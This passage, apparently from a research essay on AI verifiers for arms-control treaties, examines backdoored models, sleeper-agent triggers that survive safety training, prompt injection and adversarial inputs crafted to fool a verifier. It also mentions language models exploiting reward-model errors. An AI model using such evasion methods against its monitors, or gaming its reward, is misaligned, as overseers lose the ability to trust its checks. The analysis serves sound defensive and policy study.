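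Telling the tampered g<sub>i</sub> from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers rely on to resist quantum computers. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in the random numbers, so an observer who checked every other step would see nothing wrong. The design's one weakness is that anyone who sees a single triggered input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

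Unlike this network, a language model has many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues present the second design as a proof of concept and leave open whether its triggers would survive further training. The design that Vafa announced has no hard limit on depth, but it requires fixed-precision inputs, a certain smoothness, and a random, compressing first layer, whereas an ordinary language model learns its first layer. So none of these theorems shows that a modern language model can hide a trigger from someone reading its weights, but no theorem guarantees that the reader would find one either. A cautious host could at least refuse any design with a frozen random layer, or insist that both sides generate the random numbers together.

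The theorems also assume that whoever holds the key can alter the input. In a treaty, the host writes the submissions, so these designs best fit a clearing trigger, which deceives the inspector. The proofs are therefore worse news for an inspector who hopes to find a planted pass than for a host who fears a planted fail. To use an accusing trigger of this kind, the inspector would need a way to get its own text in front of the model, and a reference number or a random challenge might be long enough to carry a signature. The host can block that route without reading the weights, by insisting that nothing the inspector writes reaches the verifier. The job 417 trigger reacts to the host's own records, so it falls outside these proofs, but the dry run would expose it.

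### Removing a trigger without finding it

If the host can't be sure of finding a trigger, it might try to destroy whatever is there. TrojAI tested this in its last year and scored each attempt by its fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success rate removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept)

If cleaning cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues report reached at least 0.94. On large language models, the highest score they show was 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after that cleaning. Ordinary further training does not reliably remove triggers either. Reese and colleagues cite the "sleeper agents" experiments, in which triggers in language models survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind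 sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a planter can rebuild any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

A more promising idea, from the same circle of cryptographers, is to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. Vafa, a coauthor, explains it with a faulty calculator. Suppose you need 595 + 1431 and suspect that the calculator gets this sum wrong. You pick a random number r, calculate 595 + r and 1431 − r, and add the two results, all on the same calculator. You repeat this with other values of r and take the most common answer. If the calculator errs on a random 15% of sums,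 each attempt, which takes three calculations, comes out right about 61% of the time. The wrong answers are scattered, so the right one soon becomes the most common, even though you never learn which sums were faulty.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to trained models in two forms. The global form produces a whole replacement model. It works when the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The method queries the suspect model to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh, trusted examples to estimate how much each one matters. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to the same list of combinations, so the replacement carries over nothing the planter chose.

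The local form cleans one answer at a time. To judge a submission, it picks two random points on a straight line through that submission, runs the suspect model on them, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the answer. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The method never runs the model on the submission itself, where the planter may have corrupted the answer.

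Both forms need only queries to the model. This weakens the case for publication, because the defence with the strongest guarantee against hidden triggers doesn't require anybody to see the weights. Two states could in principle put the local method inside the sealed machine as a wrapper around the model. Both would have read the wrapper, while the model's weights stayed hidden from the host.

The difficulty is that the method assumes the true answers come from nature and follow a simple pattern, and that it can draw random inputs from a known distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that secure cleaning of this kind requires some assumption about the data. The warhead scheme of Lyu and colleagues might come close to meeting the method's assumptions if the task were to estimate the amount of fissile material from 1,024 detector counts, since a simple weighted sum of the counts might give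 a fair estimate. Even then, the suspect model would already have to be very accurate. In the basic version for linear functions, its errors on most inputs must be smaller than the final error by a factor of 20 times the number of detector counts, or about 20,000. The method can't yet be applied to a verifier that reads code, because nobody knows of a simple formula for compliance and drawing characters at random doesn't produce a training record.

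Randomised smoothing takes less compute and has fewer requirements. It adds random noise to a submission many times and takes the majority verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ and 99% of the noisy copies get the same verdict, a theorem that Vafa presents guarantees that the smoothed verdict stays the same for every input within a distance of 2.3σ of the submission. This defeats triggers that rely on a small change to the input. But a planter who knows the amount of noise can use a bigger change, or make the verifier give the wrong verdict on all inputs near a chosen submission, and the smoothed verdict will then be stable but wrong. Like the line method, smoothing needs numerical inputs, since adding noise to code usually breaks it.

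All of these methods change the verifier, so they need the inspector's consent. The global form replaces the model that both sides sealed. The local form and smoothing keep it but can overrule its verdicts. If the inspector lets the host do the cleaning, the host could remove the model's ability to detect violations or add a clearing trigger. The two states could avoid this by agreeing on the procedure, the trusted examples and the random numbers, running the procedure separately on the same starting weights, and comparing fingerprints of the results. They would also need to agree on what counts as a clean model. The 2024 paper leaves that choice to a single defender, but the two parties to a treaty have opposite fears.

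Even honest cleaning usually makes the verifier somewhat less accurate, whether or not there was a trigger. Suppose it raises the rate of wrongful fails from one in 1,000 submissions to five in 1,000. In the treaty with 1,000 submissions a year, the chance of more than five false alarms a year would rise from 0.06% to about 38%. The host would have protected itself from a deliberate false accusation that might never have come, but it would face an average of five accidental ones a year instead of one. Another way to build trust is for the two states to retrain the verifier jointly, using random numbers that neither controls. As with cleaning, both would then have to accept the new model afresh.

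### What a clean inspection entitles the host to believe

Suppose the host thinks there is a 20% chance that the inspector has planted a trigger. Suppose also that the host's search catches nine out of ten ordinary triggers and wrongly flags one in 20 clean models. These figures are made up, though the search's error rates are not far from those in TrojAI's better rounds. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a planted trigger falls from 20% to about 2.6%.

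Suppose instead that one planted trigger in four is undetectable, meaning the search flags it no more often than it flags a clean model. After the same clean result, the chance that the model contains a planted trigger is 7.6%. If the inspector would only ever use an undetectable trigger, the chance stays at 20%. The value of a clean inspection therefore depends on who the host is worried about. The search protects well against a careless contractor or poisoned data from the internet, but much less well against the opponent a host must plan for under a treaty, which is a state with its own cryptographers, years to prepare and a say in the model's design. For a large language model that returns only a verdict, even the 90% detection rate is optimistic.

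The dry run works even against undetectable triggers, because it tests the exact submission the host is about to hand over, regardless of how the trigger works. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, and the inspector can't add anything to that input, the host will know every verdict in advance. The host could do the dry run with a sealed copy that it can run but not read. But it could also use that copy to predict the verdict on a disguised violation just as reliably.

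## What the weights let the host do: craft evidence that passes

A host that can predict verdicts reliably can look for a wrong one in its favour. Let F be the set of submissions the host could really produce, T(x) the truth about a submission x, and f(x) the verifier's verdict on it. Crafting a submission means finding an x that meets three conditions:

x ∈ F, T(x) = violation, f(x) = pass

The first condition limits the host most. A submission in F has to agree with whatever else the inspector can check, such as the electricity a data centre used or the number of chips in it. It also has to leave the violation worth committing, because a disguise that ruins a hidden training run gains the host nothing. If the host can swap in the record of an innocent job, it doesn't need to craft anything, and other parts of the treaty have to prevent the swap.

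Computer scientists usually study a narrower search. In Stanford's *AI security*, a 2026 lecture from a computer security course, the attacker starts from a given input x and looks for an x′ that changes the model's output as much as possible while differing from x by less than a bound B. The defender must ensure that no input has such a neighbour. Researchers set the bound so that a person looking at the picture would notice nothing odd. With a verdict-only verifier, nobody on the inspector's side looks at the submission, so the host's disguise can be as crude as it likes, provided it stays within F.

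### What the weights add to the search

With the weights, the host can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the submission would move the verifier's internal score. For the 1,024 detector counts in the Chinese warhead scheme, this takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. A host that could only try altered inputs and see the score would need more than 1,000 runs to learn the same thing. If it saw only pass or fail, it would learn nothing from most of those runs, because a small change rarely flips a verdict.

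The host can also test as many disguises in private as its resources allow. Suppose one disguise in 10,000 fools the verifier. A host that tried its disguises in real inspections would expect thousands of failures before the first success, and each failure would bring a closer inspection. On its own computers, it could test 30,000 disguises without the inspector learning of the failures. If the disguises succeed or fail independently, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes.

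Finally, the host learns the result before it decides whether to cheat. A state that would never accept a 10% risk of exposure might cheat if it knew the verifier would pass its evidence. This certainty depends on the same conditions as the honest host's dry run. Requiring the host to commit to its evidence doesn't help, because the host can finish its search first and then commit to the crafted file. Hiding the weights would remove only part of the host's advantage, since inputs crafted against one model often fool another.

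The closest everyday equivalent may be an ad blocker that recognises advertisements by their appearance. Stanford's lecture calls this the hardest setting for a machine learning model, partly because a copy of the model ships in every browser. A publisher can test an advertisement against its own copy and add a transparent mask that gets the advertisement past the blocker.

### Changing a file and changing an object

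A host has almost complete control over a file. It can write the same program in many different ways and produce new versions with little effort. Gradients are less useful for text than for images, but private trials work equally well for both. The code still has to run, though, and the logs have to match the code and any records the inspector already holds.

A verifier that reads code and documents written by the host is also exposed to prompt injection, a danger that detector counts don't pose. A language model may treat part of what it reads as an instruction, and the host has the most to gain by misleading the verifier. In an example from Stanford's lecture, a second model is asked whether a conversation contains an injection and answers no because the injected text tells it to.

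Physical evidence is harder to shape, but the lecture also reproduces results by Sharif and colleagues (2016), who fooled face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. In one case, the system mistook a person wearing the frames for a specific other person 88% of the time, and 75% of the time after the researchers raised its threshold for accepting a match. They estimated that designing a pair would take up to about four and a half hours on a laptop. On another of their systems, a stricter threshold cut the share of impostors accepted from 0.4% to zero, but it also cut the share of genuine matches accepted from 92% to 41%. A treaty verifier that accepted only 41% of compliant submissions would raise about 590 false alarms a year.

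A nuclear warhead costs far more than paper frames. To change the detector counts in the Chinese scheme, the host would have to change what emits the neutrons or what they pass through, and each new design takes material and time to build. The host can search for designs in simulation first, but the counts vary by chance between measurements, so even with a perfect copy of the network, it can't be sure a fake will pass. Lyu and colleagues tested only fakes that weren't designed to fool the network, so their results don't show how much better a fake could do within the limits of physics.

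These limits apply only if the inspector controls the measurement. If the host records it and hands over the data, the inspector is again judging a file the host supplied.

### One search for auditing and evasion

An honest host would use trigger inversion to audit the weights, working backwards from a wrong verdict to an input that causes it. A cheating host needs the same search. It can find weaknesses planted by a saboteur as well as those that came from ordinary training, and a cheating host can use either kind.

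Reese and colleagues studied the unplanned kind, natural Trojans. They give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of site and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. A state could build a soccer field on a military base and, without forging anything, have a fair chance that the model would label the base a school.

The TrojAI test team ran the same patch search on clean and tampered models that classify traffic signs. The small patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. On the tampered models, the team examined the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time. When the type of sign under attack had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the mistake the planter had intended, and most of them looked like the original trigger. This made the search a good auditing tool. But when the team excluded the patches that had recovered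 a trigger, the search worked about as well against clean models as against tampered ones. Plain black patches and random noise placed in the background had no effect, so the search itself mattered.

Reese and colleagues found that planted triggers worked almost every time and natural patches were less reliable, and concluded that natural weaknesses are milder. This difference helps an honest auditor, who can report the near-perfect triggers and ignore the rest. It reassures the inspector less, because the success rate measures how many images one patch can fool. A cheating host needs only one submission to pass, and can search for a change that works on that submission alone.

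Another test found a weakness that a host could exploit just by choosing when to act. The team trained an image model on a public collection of over a million satellite photographs, covering about 60 types of site, and looked for conditions that affected its error rate. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate for the rest of the day by more than chance could plausibly explain. A host could find such a pattern without the weights, by running a sealed copy of the model many times on labelled photographs.

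Natural weaknesses may also make auditing less reliable. In most of the TrojAI rounds examined, at least half of the research teams wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. These models tended to have had more adversarial training, the standard method of hardening a model by including crafted inputs in its training data. The pattern didn't hold in every round, and the study didn't establish a cause. If it holds for treaty verifiers, hardening a clean verifier against a cheating host would make an honest host more likely to wrongly flag it.

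Access for auditing is therefore hard to separate from access for evasion. The two states could agree that the host must report every flaw it finds, but the inspector couldn't enforce this, because a host that reported five flaws and hid a sixth would look the same as one that reported everything. The inspector could run the same search and repair what it found before sealing the model, but the host would need only one usable flaw that the inspector had missed.

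### How well hardened models hold up

If the inspector could build a verifier that resists crafted submissions, publishing the weights would do much less harm. Researchers have been trying to harden image classifiers since about 2013, and a public leaderboard called *RobustBench* tracks their progress. It tests hardened models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which make full use of the weights. The main score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when attacked.

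*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 hardened models in four parts of the leaderboard with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model in each of the three parts that limit how much each colour value in an image may change. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000.

| Test | Largest change to any colour value | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
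|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1% | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.6% | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attacks flipped about a fifth of the answers that the most robust model had got right, and on CIFAR-100 they flipped two-fifths. Undefended models do far worse. According to *Double Visual Defense* (2025), ordinary CLIP, a vision model that many multimodal language models use to read images, is "completely non-robust", though it performs well in everyday use. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), language models with hardened vision parts held up much better, but they still lost a good deal of accuracy as the attacks were allowed to change the images more.

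A one-in-five chance of fooling the verifier may not deter a state, because that figure is an average over images the attacker didn't choose, and a host can choose which version of its violation to submit. If the host had ten versions, and the attack had an independent one-in-five chance of working on each, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes, and it would know which one before submitting anything.

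The leaderboard also restricts the attacker to one kind of small change. A treaty host has no such restriction, and hardening a model against one kind of change doesn't carry over well to others. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested attacks that change only a few pixels but can change them a lot. One model, hardened against small changes spread over the whole image, kept an accuracy of 7.5% when the attacker could alter 20 of the 1,024 pixels. A model trained to resist changes to a few pixels kept about 35%. Across ten models from the leaderboard, *Auto-ART* (2026) found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points when it took the worst result over several kinds of change.

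Every robust accuracy figure is also an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a new attack broke 455 CIFAR-10 test cases that an established attack missed, but it missed 263 that the established attack broke. Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. The most robust models in the table use the method described in *MeanSparse* (2024), which filters out small variations in a network's internal signals. An attack designed around that filter did better than a standard one, although the filter still gave a significant benefit.

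Hardening lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, and on CIFAR-100 the difference is 21 points. Differences in design explain part of this, but Bunzel still found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points between models of the same or a similar design. A loss anywhere near this size would be unacceptable in a verifier. If hardening made it wrongly fail just 0.6% more of the compliant submissions, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 loss, the host would face six more false alarms a year.

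These figures may not transfer directly to treaty verifiers. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, and a verifier with two possible verdicts and a narrow task might be easier to harden than a classifier with 1,000 categories. A verifier that reads code would also face changes that no image benchmark measures. But the figures do show that a decade of work on a simple, well-defined version of the problem has not produced a model that is safe to give to an attacker.

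### What heavy optimization does to a score

The same problem appears whenever someone optimizes against a learned judge. Engineers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. Early in training, higher scores usually mean better answers. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while the real quality levels off and may fall, because the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes. Reese and colleagues mention one such mistake, a bias toward longer answers. A language model trained hard against that reward model will write longer answers whether or not the added length improves them.

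Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently along bell curves of the same width. If someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, its quality and its error will each be, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations above their means, so half of its lead over the average score will come from the judge's error. If the errors vary more than the quality does, most of the lead will come from error.

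For a treaty verifier the result is worse, because every candidate in the host's search is a violation, so any gain in score comes entirely from error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 disguises would benefit from an error of about 3.2 standard deviations, and the highest-scoring of a million from about 4.9. Random trials therefore give diminishing returns, and a wide safety margin can defeat them. If a typical violation scored six standard deviations below the pass mark, only about one disguise in a billion would pass by luck. But a host with the weights doesn't have to rely on luck, because it can use the gradient to find changes that raise the score.

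### Car makers and a published test

European emissions tests show what can happen when the inspected party knows the test in detail and can practise for it. Before selling a car, a maker had to measure its carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory on a published driving cycle, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Makers could run the same cycle privately as often as they wanted while designing the car.

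*From Laboratory to Road* (2017), a report by the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared the official figures with fuel use on the road for about 1.1 million vehicles in eight countries. It found that real emissions exceeded official ones by about 9% for new cars in 2001 and 42% in 2016. The next update, in 2019, used more data and put the gap at about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017.

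Gaming caused only part of the gap. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* lists driving style and traffic among the causes, and the NEDC was a poor imitation of normal driving. These factors help explain why a gap existed in 2001, but they less easily explain why it became more than four times as wide. TNO (2016), the Dutch research organisation, called the divergence "well known but poorly understood". It also attributed the gap to makers exploiting flexibilities in the test rules and fitting technology that did well in the test but saved little fuel on the road. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) stressed that the flexibilities were permitted and that it was not accusing manufacturers of wrongdoing.

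That second type of cause is close to over-optimization against a judge. Engineers made a real change to the car, and without anyone having to lie, the score improved much more than the thing it was supposed to measure. The "dieselgate" scandal, which ICCT helped to uncover, concerned nitrogen oxides rather than carbon dioxide, and it went further. Volkswagen had written software that recognised the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test was running.

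In 2017 the European Union began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a more realistic test. ICCT (2016) had predicted that the new test would roughly halve the gap but that its loopholes could let the gap grow again. Both parts of the prediction seem to have come true. For cars registered in 2021, the European Commission found a gap of 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. A separate ICCT study of cars registered in Germany found that the gap grew from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The two sets of figures come from different data, so their levels aren't comparable, but the rise within the German figures is evidence that the gap has grown again.

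Regulators responded by checking cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. According to the European Commission, new cars registered since 2021 must carry a meter that records fuel use, and national authorities must test cars already in service. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) used meter data from about 8 million cars. An AI treaty inspector may have no similar check, because it would use a verifier precisely when it can't see the host's real activities. It would then have no way to measure the gap between the verifier's verdicts and the host's actual compliance, and might not notice if the gap grew.

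The comparison with car makers may understate the threat in some ways and overstate it in others. Car makers had to change physical machines and had no gradient to follow, so their search was slower than a search over files would be. But dozens of companies had a commercial reason to exploit the test every year, and most of what they did was legal, whereas a state that broke a treaty would risk much more.

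### Chemical inspectors and a published library

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a system that looks more like a published verifier. Its inspectors check chemical plants with an instrument that separates a sample into its components and records a spectrum for each. Software then compares each spectrum with a library of known substances to identify the component. The instrument must also act as an information barrier. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* quotes the original requirement that the equipment identify chemicals relevant to the inspection and suppress information about everything else.

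OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, written in about 2014, describes a "restricted" mode that protects trade secrets in this way. In this mode, inspectors can't search the large commercial libraries they normally use alongside OPCW's own, so they may be unable to identify everything in the sample. OPCW also warns that its own library may lack the forbidden chemical that a particular plant is making.

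Hosts can find out what is in that library. OPCW (2026) offered member states copies of version 28, including the smaller library that inspectors use on site. Member states also help choose the contents. Under OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024), at least three specialists review each new entry before the Executive Council, which consists of member states, approves it. The host can also narrow the search, because inspectors may use data on chemicals outside the treaty's official lists only if the inspected state agrees. OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that at industrial sites, the plant's own staff collect the samples.

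So a host could test its own samples against the same library before the inspectors arrive, much as it could run a published verifier. The system can tolerate this because a substance's spectrum depends on its structure, so a plant that knows the library entry for a forbidden chemical still can't change that chemical's spectrum. The host mainly learns which substances are missing from the library.

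The OPCW can limit the damage in two ways. It updates the library every year, and its scientific advisers have pressed for data on relevant chemicals outside the official lists. Inspectors also divide each sample into eight portions, leaving one with the host, using two on site and keeping five in reserve. If the result is in doubt, at least two independent off-site laboratories analyse the reserve. Neither measure depends on keeping the library secret. But there is no equivalent of the road measurements in the emissions case to show how much evasion gets through, so the system's long use is only weak evidence that publication is safe.

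Both sides can also find gaps in the library by reading its list of substances, and the OPCW can add a missing one without affecting how the software identifies the others. By contrast, a host with a neural network verifier's weights might find a gap that nobody else knows about. If the inspector did discover it, retraining the model to close it could change the verdicts on other submissions and open new gaps.

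## How much secrecy is worth when the host can build its own copy

Hiding the weights protects the inspector only if the host does worse without them. The value of secrecy is the difference between two chances:

value of secrecy = P(host fools the verifier with the weights) − P(host fools it without them)

If having the weights would raise the host's chance of fooling the verifier from 20% to 100%, hiding them is worth 80 percentage points. But if the host would succeed 95% of the time without them, the inspector would be giving up the host's trust for a gain of at most five points.

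The second chance is the hard one to estimate. A host without the weights can build a substitute model, craft a submission that fools it, and hope that the submission also fools the verifier. The host can also steal the weights or try to learn from the verifier's past verdicts. Stanford's lecture states flatly that "hiding weights does not protect against adversarial examples", but how often a substitute works varies widely between experiments.

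A failed disguise also does the host more harm when the weights are hidden, because the first real test is the submission itself and the inspector sees the result. A disguise with a 20% chance of passing has an 80% chance of leading inspectors to a real violation. Many states would not take that risk, even though security researchers would call such a verifier vulnerable.

### Crafting against a substitute

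An input crafted against one model transfers if it also fools another. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured transfer between detectors that classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (the general training a model gets before it specialises) and five sets of training images. For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated pictures so that it would call them authentic, changing no colour value by more than 3.1%. They then tested the altered pictures on all the other detectors.

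They used two attacks, a version of AutoAttack and one that searched for changes that would still work after small random rotations, shifts and noise. The table gives the average share of pictures that got past a detector that had caught them before the attack.

| What the attacker works with | AutoAttack version | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own weights | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| One substitute, averaged over all substitutes | 7.2% | 19.5% |
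| Best result from many dissimilar substitutes | 29.7% | 62.6% |
| Best result from all 59 substitutes | 91.9% | 90.0% |

For the second attack, secrecy is therefore worth about 80, 37 or 10 points, depending on which row describes the host. In the last two rows, a picture counts as a success if any of its altered versions worked. In the third row, the substitutes shared neither the target's design nor its full training set, and the two attacks together supplied 60 or 80 versions of each picture. At least one version worked 64.5% of the time. Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's details does not show that it is robust, but they describe these figures as upper bounds because an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which version to use.

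A treaty host gets that feedback only by submitting. If it has to pick one version without it, its chance of success is closer to the figure in the second row, though it could improve the odds by choosing a version that fools most of its own substitutes. A sealed copy for dry runs would let the host get the feedback in private, so the inspector would lose much of what it gained by hiding the weights.

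The host's attacks succeed even more often if its substitute resembles the verifier. With other features held constant, shared pretraining raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points for the first attack and 21.3 for the second. Sharing the exact network design added 22.3 and 13.5 points. This is a problem for the inspector because few states would train a capable language model from scratch just to verify a treaty. They would adapt an existing one, and the host could adapt the same one. Any plan to publish a base model and hide only the last stage of its training has the same problem.

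The detectors in this study were mediocre, ranking a manipulated picture above an authentic one only about 75% of the time on average across a mixed set of manipulations, so the figures may not hold for better models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They altered pictures using only publicly available vision models and a technique known for about a decade, then showed the pictures to commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, whose weights they did not have. The attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time in the two main groups of tests.

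The low end of that range comes from a harder goal than a treaty host would have. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities so that models would mistake each one for a specific other celebrity. This worked in 22% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, but the models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. A cheating host's goal is closer to avoiding recognition, or to getting past a content filter. When the researchers altered explicit pictures that three image generators had refused to edit, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of them.

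Attacks on pictures with prominent writing needed changes about four times as large, and the models often still read the writing correctly. A verifier that reads code and logs as text may therefore be harder to fool by transfer than one that processes images. This is weak reassurance, since Stanford's lecture also cites a 2023 program that automatically writes jailbreaks that transfer between language models.

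Nobody knows how far better training could reduce transfer, but there is a theorem about the possibilities. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every classification task has at least one of the following:

- A defence that answers crafted inputs correctly or detects them.
- A transferable attack, whose inputs look like ordinary data but fool every defender with comparable resources.
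- A watermark, meaning inputs that trip up one particular model but not a model that someone else trained from scratch.

Secrecy would be worth nothing if the verifier had a perfect defence, because the host couldn't fool it even with the weights, or if the host had a transferable attack, which would work without them. Secrecy helps when the verifier makes mistakes that the host's copy doesn't share. This happens in the watermark case, although there the model's maker prepares the inputs and the model together. Głuch and colleagues used cryptography to construct an artificial task with a transferable attack. It is not known which of the three (a watermark, a perfect defence or a transferable attack) exist for checking a treaty.

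### Learning from past verdicts

An attacker who sees only a model's decisions can still find its weak points by asking often enough. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, counted what this costs. They separated ordinary queries from flagged ones, which the model recognises as bad, and wrote the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × cost of a query) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

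In tests on an image classifier, existing attacks needed between 328 and 9,731 queries for a typical picture, and at least half of those queries were flagged. The most efficient attack had 244 flagged queries. A stealthier version cut flagged queries by slightly more than half but needed more harmless ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports an even better trade-off.

Under the treaty with 1,000 submissions a year, a host could not get away with even 100 flagged queries, because each would bring a closer inspection. Inspectors would catch the host long before it learned enough to fool the verifier.

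In the stealthier attacks, the attacker starts from an input that passes and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, so only the last step fails. A host could do something similar by submitting legal jobs that look more and more like violations. When one finally failed, the inspectors would find nothing wrong. But the limit on leaks through verdicts applies here too. If the host keeps its failures to five a year, it can learn at most 43 bits about the verifier from 1,000 verdicts. It would also learn where false alarms begin, which is only indirect evidence of where missed violations begin.

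The host can train a substitute without the verifier's verdicts, because it knows which of its own jobs would break the treaty and can label the training examples itself.

### Stealing the weights

Theft would give the host everything that publication would. If q is the chance that the host steals the weights, the value of secrecy shrinks to

(1 − q) × (chance with the weights − chance without them)

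A gap of 80 points is worth only 56 if the chance of theft is 30%. The formula leaves out the further harm of an undetected theft, after which the inspector will go on trusting every pass. An inspector who had published the weights would know to discount a pass.

Secrets are hard to protect inside equipment that an opponent can handle. TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, armies and power companies use around the world. ETSI, the standards body behind it, kept the encryption algorithms secret for more than 25 years and showed them only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. Three researchers at a Dutch consultancy then recovered the algorithms by reverse engineering. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), reports five serious vulnerabilities,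 two of them critical.

A treaty verifier would be better protected than a radio, with seals, cameras and visits from the inspector, but it would also face a state with far more money than a consultancy. Scher and Thiergart warn that the secure modes of existing AI chips may not withstand well-resourced states.

### The case for a verifier the host cannot read

Despite these weaknesses, withholding the weights can work well when a violation takes many steps and the inspector needs to catch only one. Scher and Thiergart propose a hidden inference classifier for this situation. Country X builds the classifier and country Y must run it, checking only how much information it sends out. They treat hiding the classifier as a standard engineering problem, much like protecting a company's proprietary model.

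They argue that such a classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because serious misuse would take many queries and a single confirmed violation would be a major breach. Suppose it catches only one forbidden query in 100. If country Y needs 1,000 of them and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing them all is about 0.004%.

Secrecy matters here because it keeps country Y from ensuring that the verifier makes the same mistake every time. With the weights, country Y could find one phrasing that always passes and use it 1,000 times. Without them, it could still guess such a phrasing from a substitute verifier, but it would have to risk the whole operation on that guess. The argument is weaker for the treaty with 1,000 submissions a year, because a hidden training run might appear in only one or two records, so the verifier would have to catch a large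 share of individual violations.

The scheme also exposes country Y to false accusations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee could examine the queries the classifier flags, using computers cut off from any network. They acknowledge that the approach depends on these checks, and that doing them without leaking secrets may be difficult for political and security reasons.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and outside testing

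Cryptographers have long distrusted schemes that depend on hiding a mechanism. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, requires that a system cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs's third rule requires keys that are easy to remember and change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should have as few as possible and make them easy to replace.

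A verifier's weights make a poor key by this standard. They are enormous, the engineers who trained them may have had access to them, and replacing them means training and certifying a new model. An approximate copy is also useful to an attacker, whereas a good cipher's key decrypts nothing if one digit is wrong. In the deepfake study, a substitute that shared little with its target except its pretraining could still be used to fool the target some of the time.

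The other argument for openness is that outsiders find flaws. After the TETRA affair, ETSI voted to release the algorithms. According to Critical Comms' *ETSI agrees to release TETRA algorithms to the public domain*, the reasoning was that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a system is in wide use. The article cites AES, the public encryption standard that protects government networks, as an example.

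Researchers have found many flaws in machine learning models but fixed few of them. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers have quickly broken most proposed defences against images crafted to fool a model, and that the rest cover only narrow kinds of attack. Outside testers could usefully tell an inspector how far to trust the verifier, but they probably couldn't make it safe to publish. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should plan as if the enemy had the system, but an inspector can do that while keeping the weights secret.

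### When a hidden rule hurts its owner

Secrecy can backfire even if nobody steals anything. Economists and computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to satisfy a rule. Typically, loan applicants open or close credit cards to improve the scores a bank uses to decide on loans.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

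(bank's error rate when applicants guess the rule) − (its error rate when they know it)

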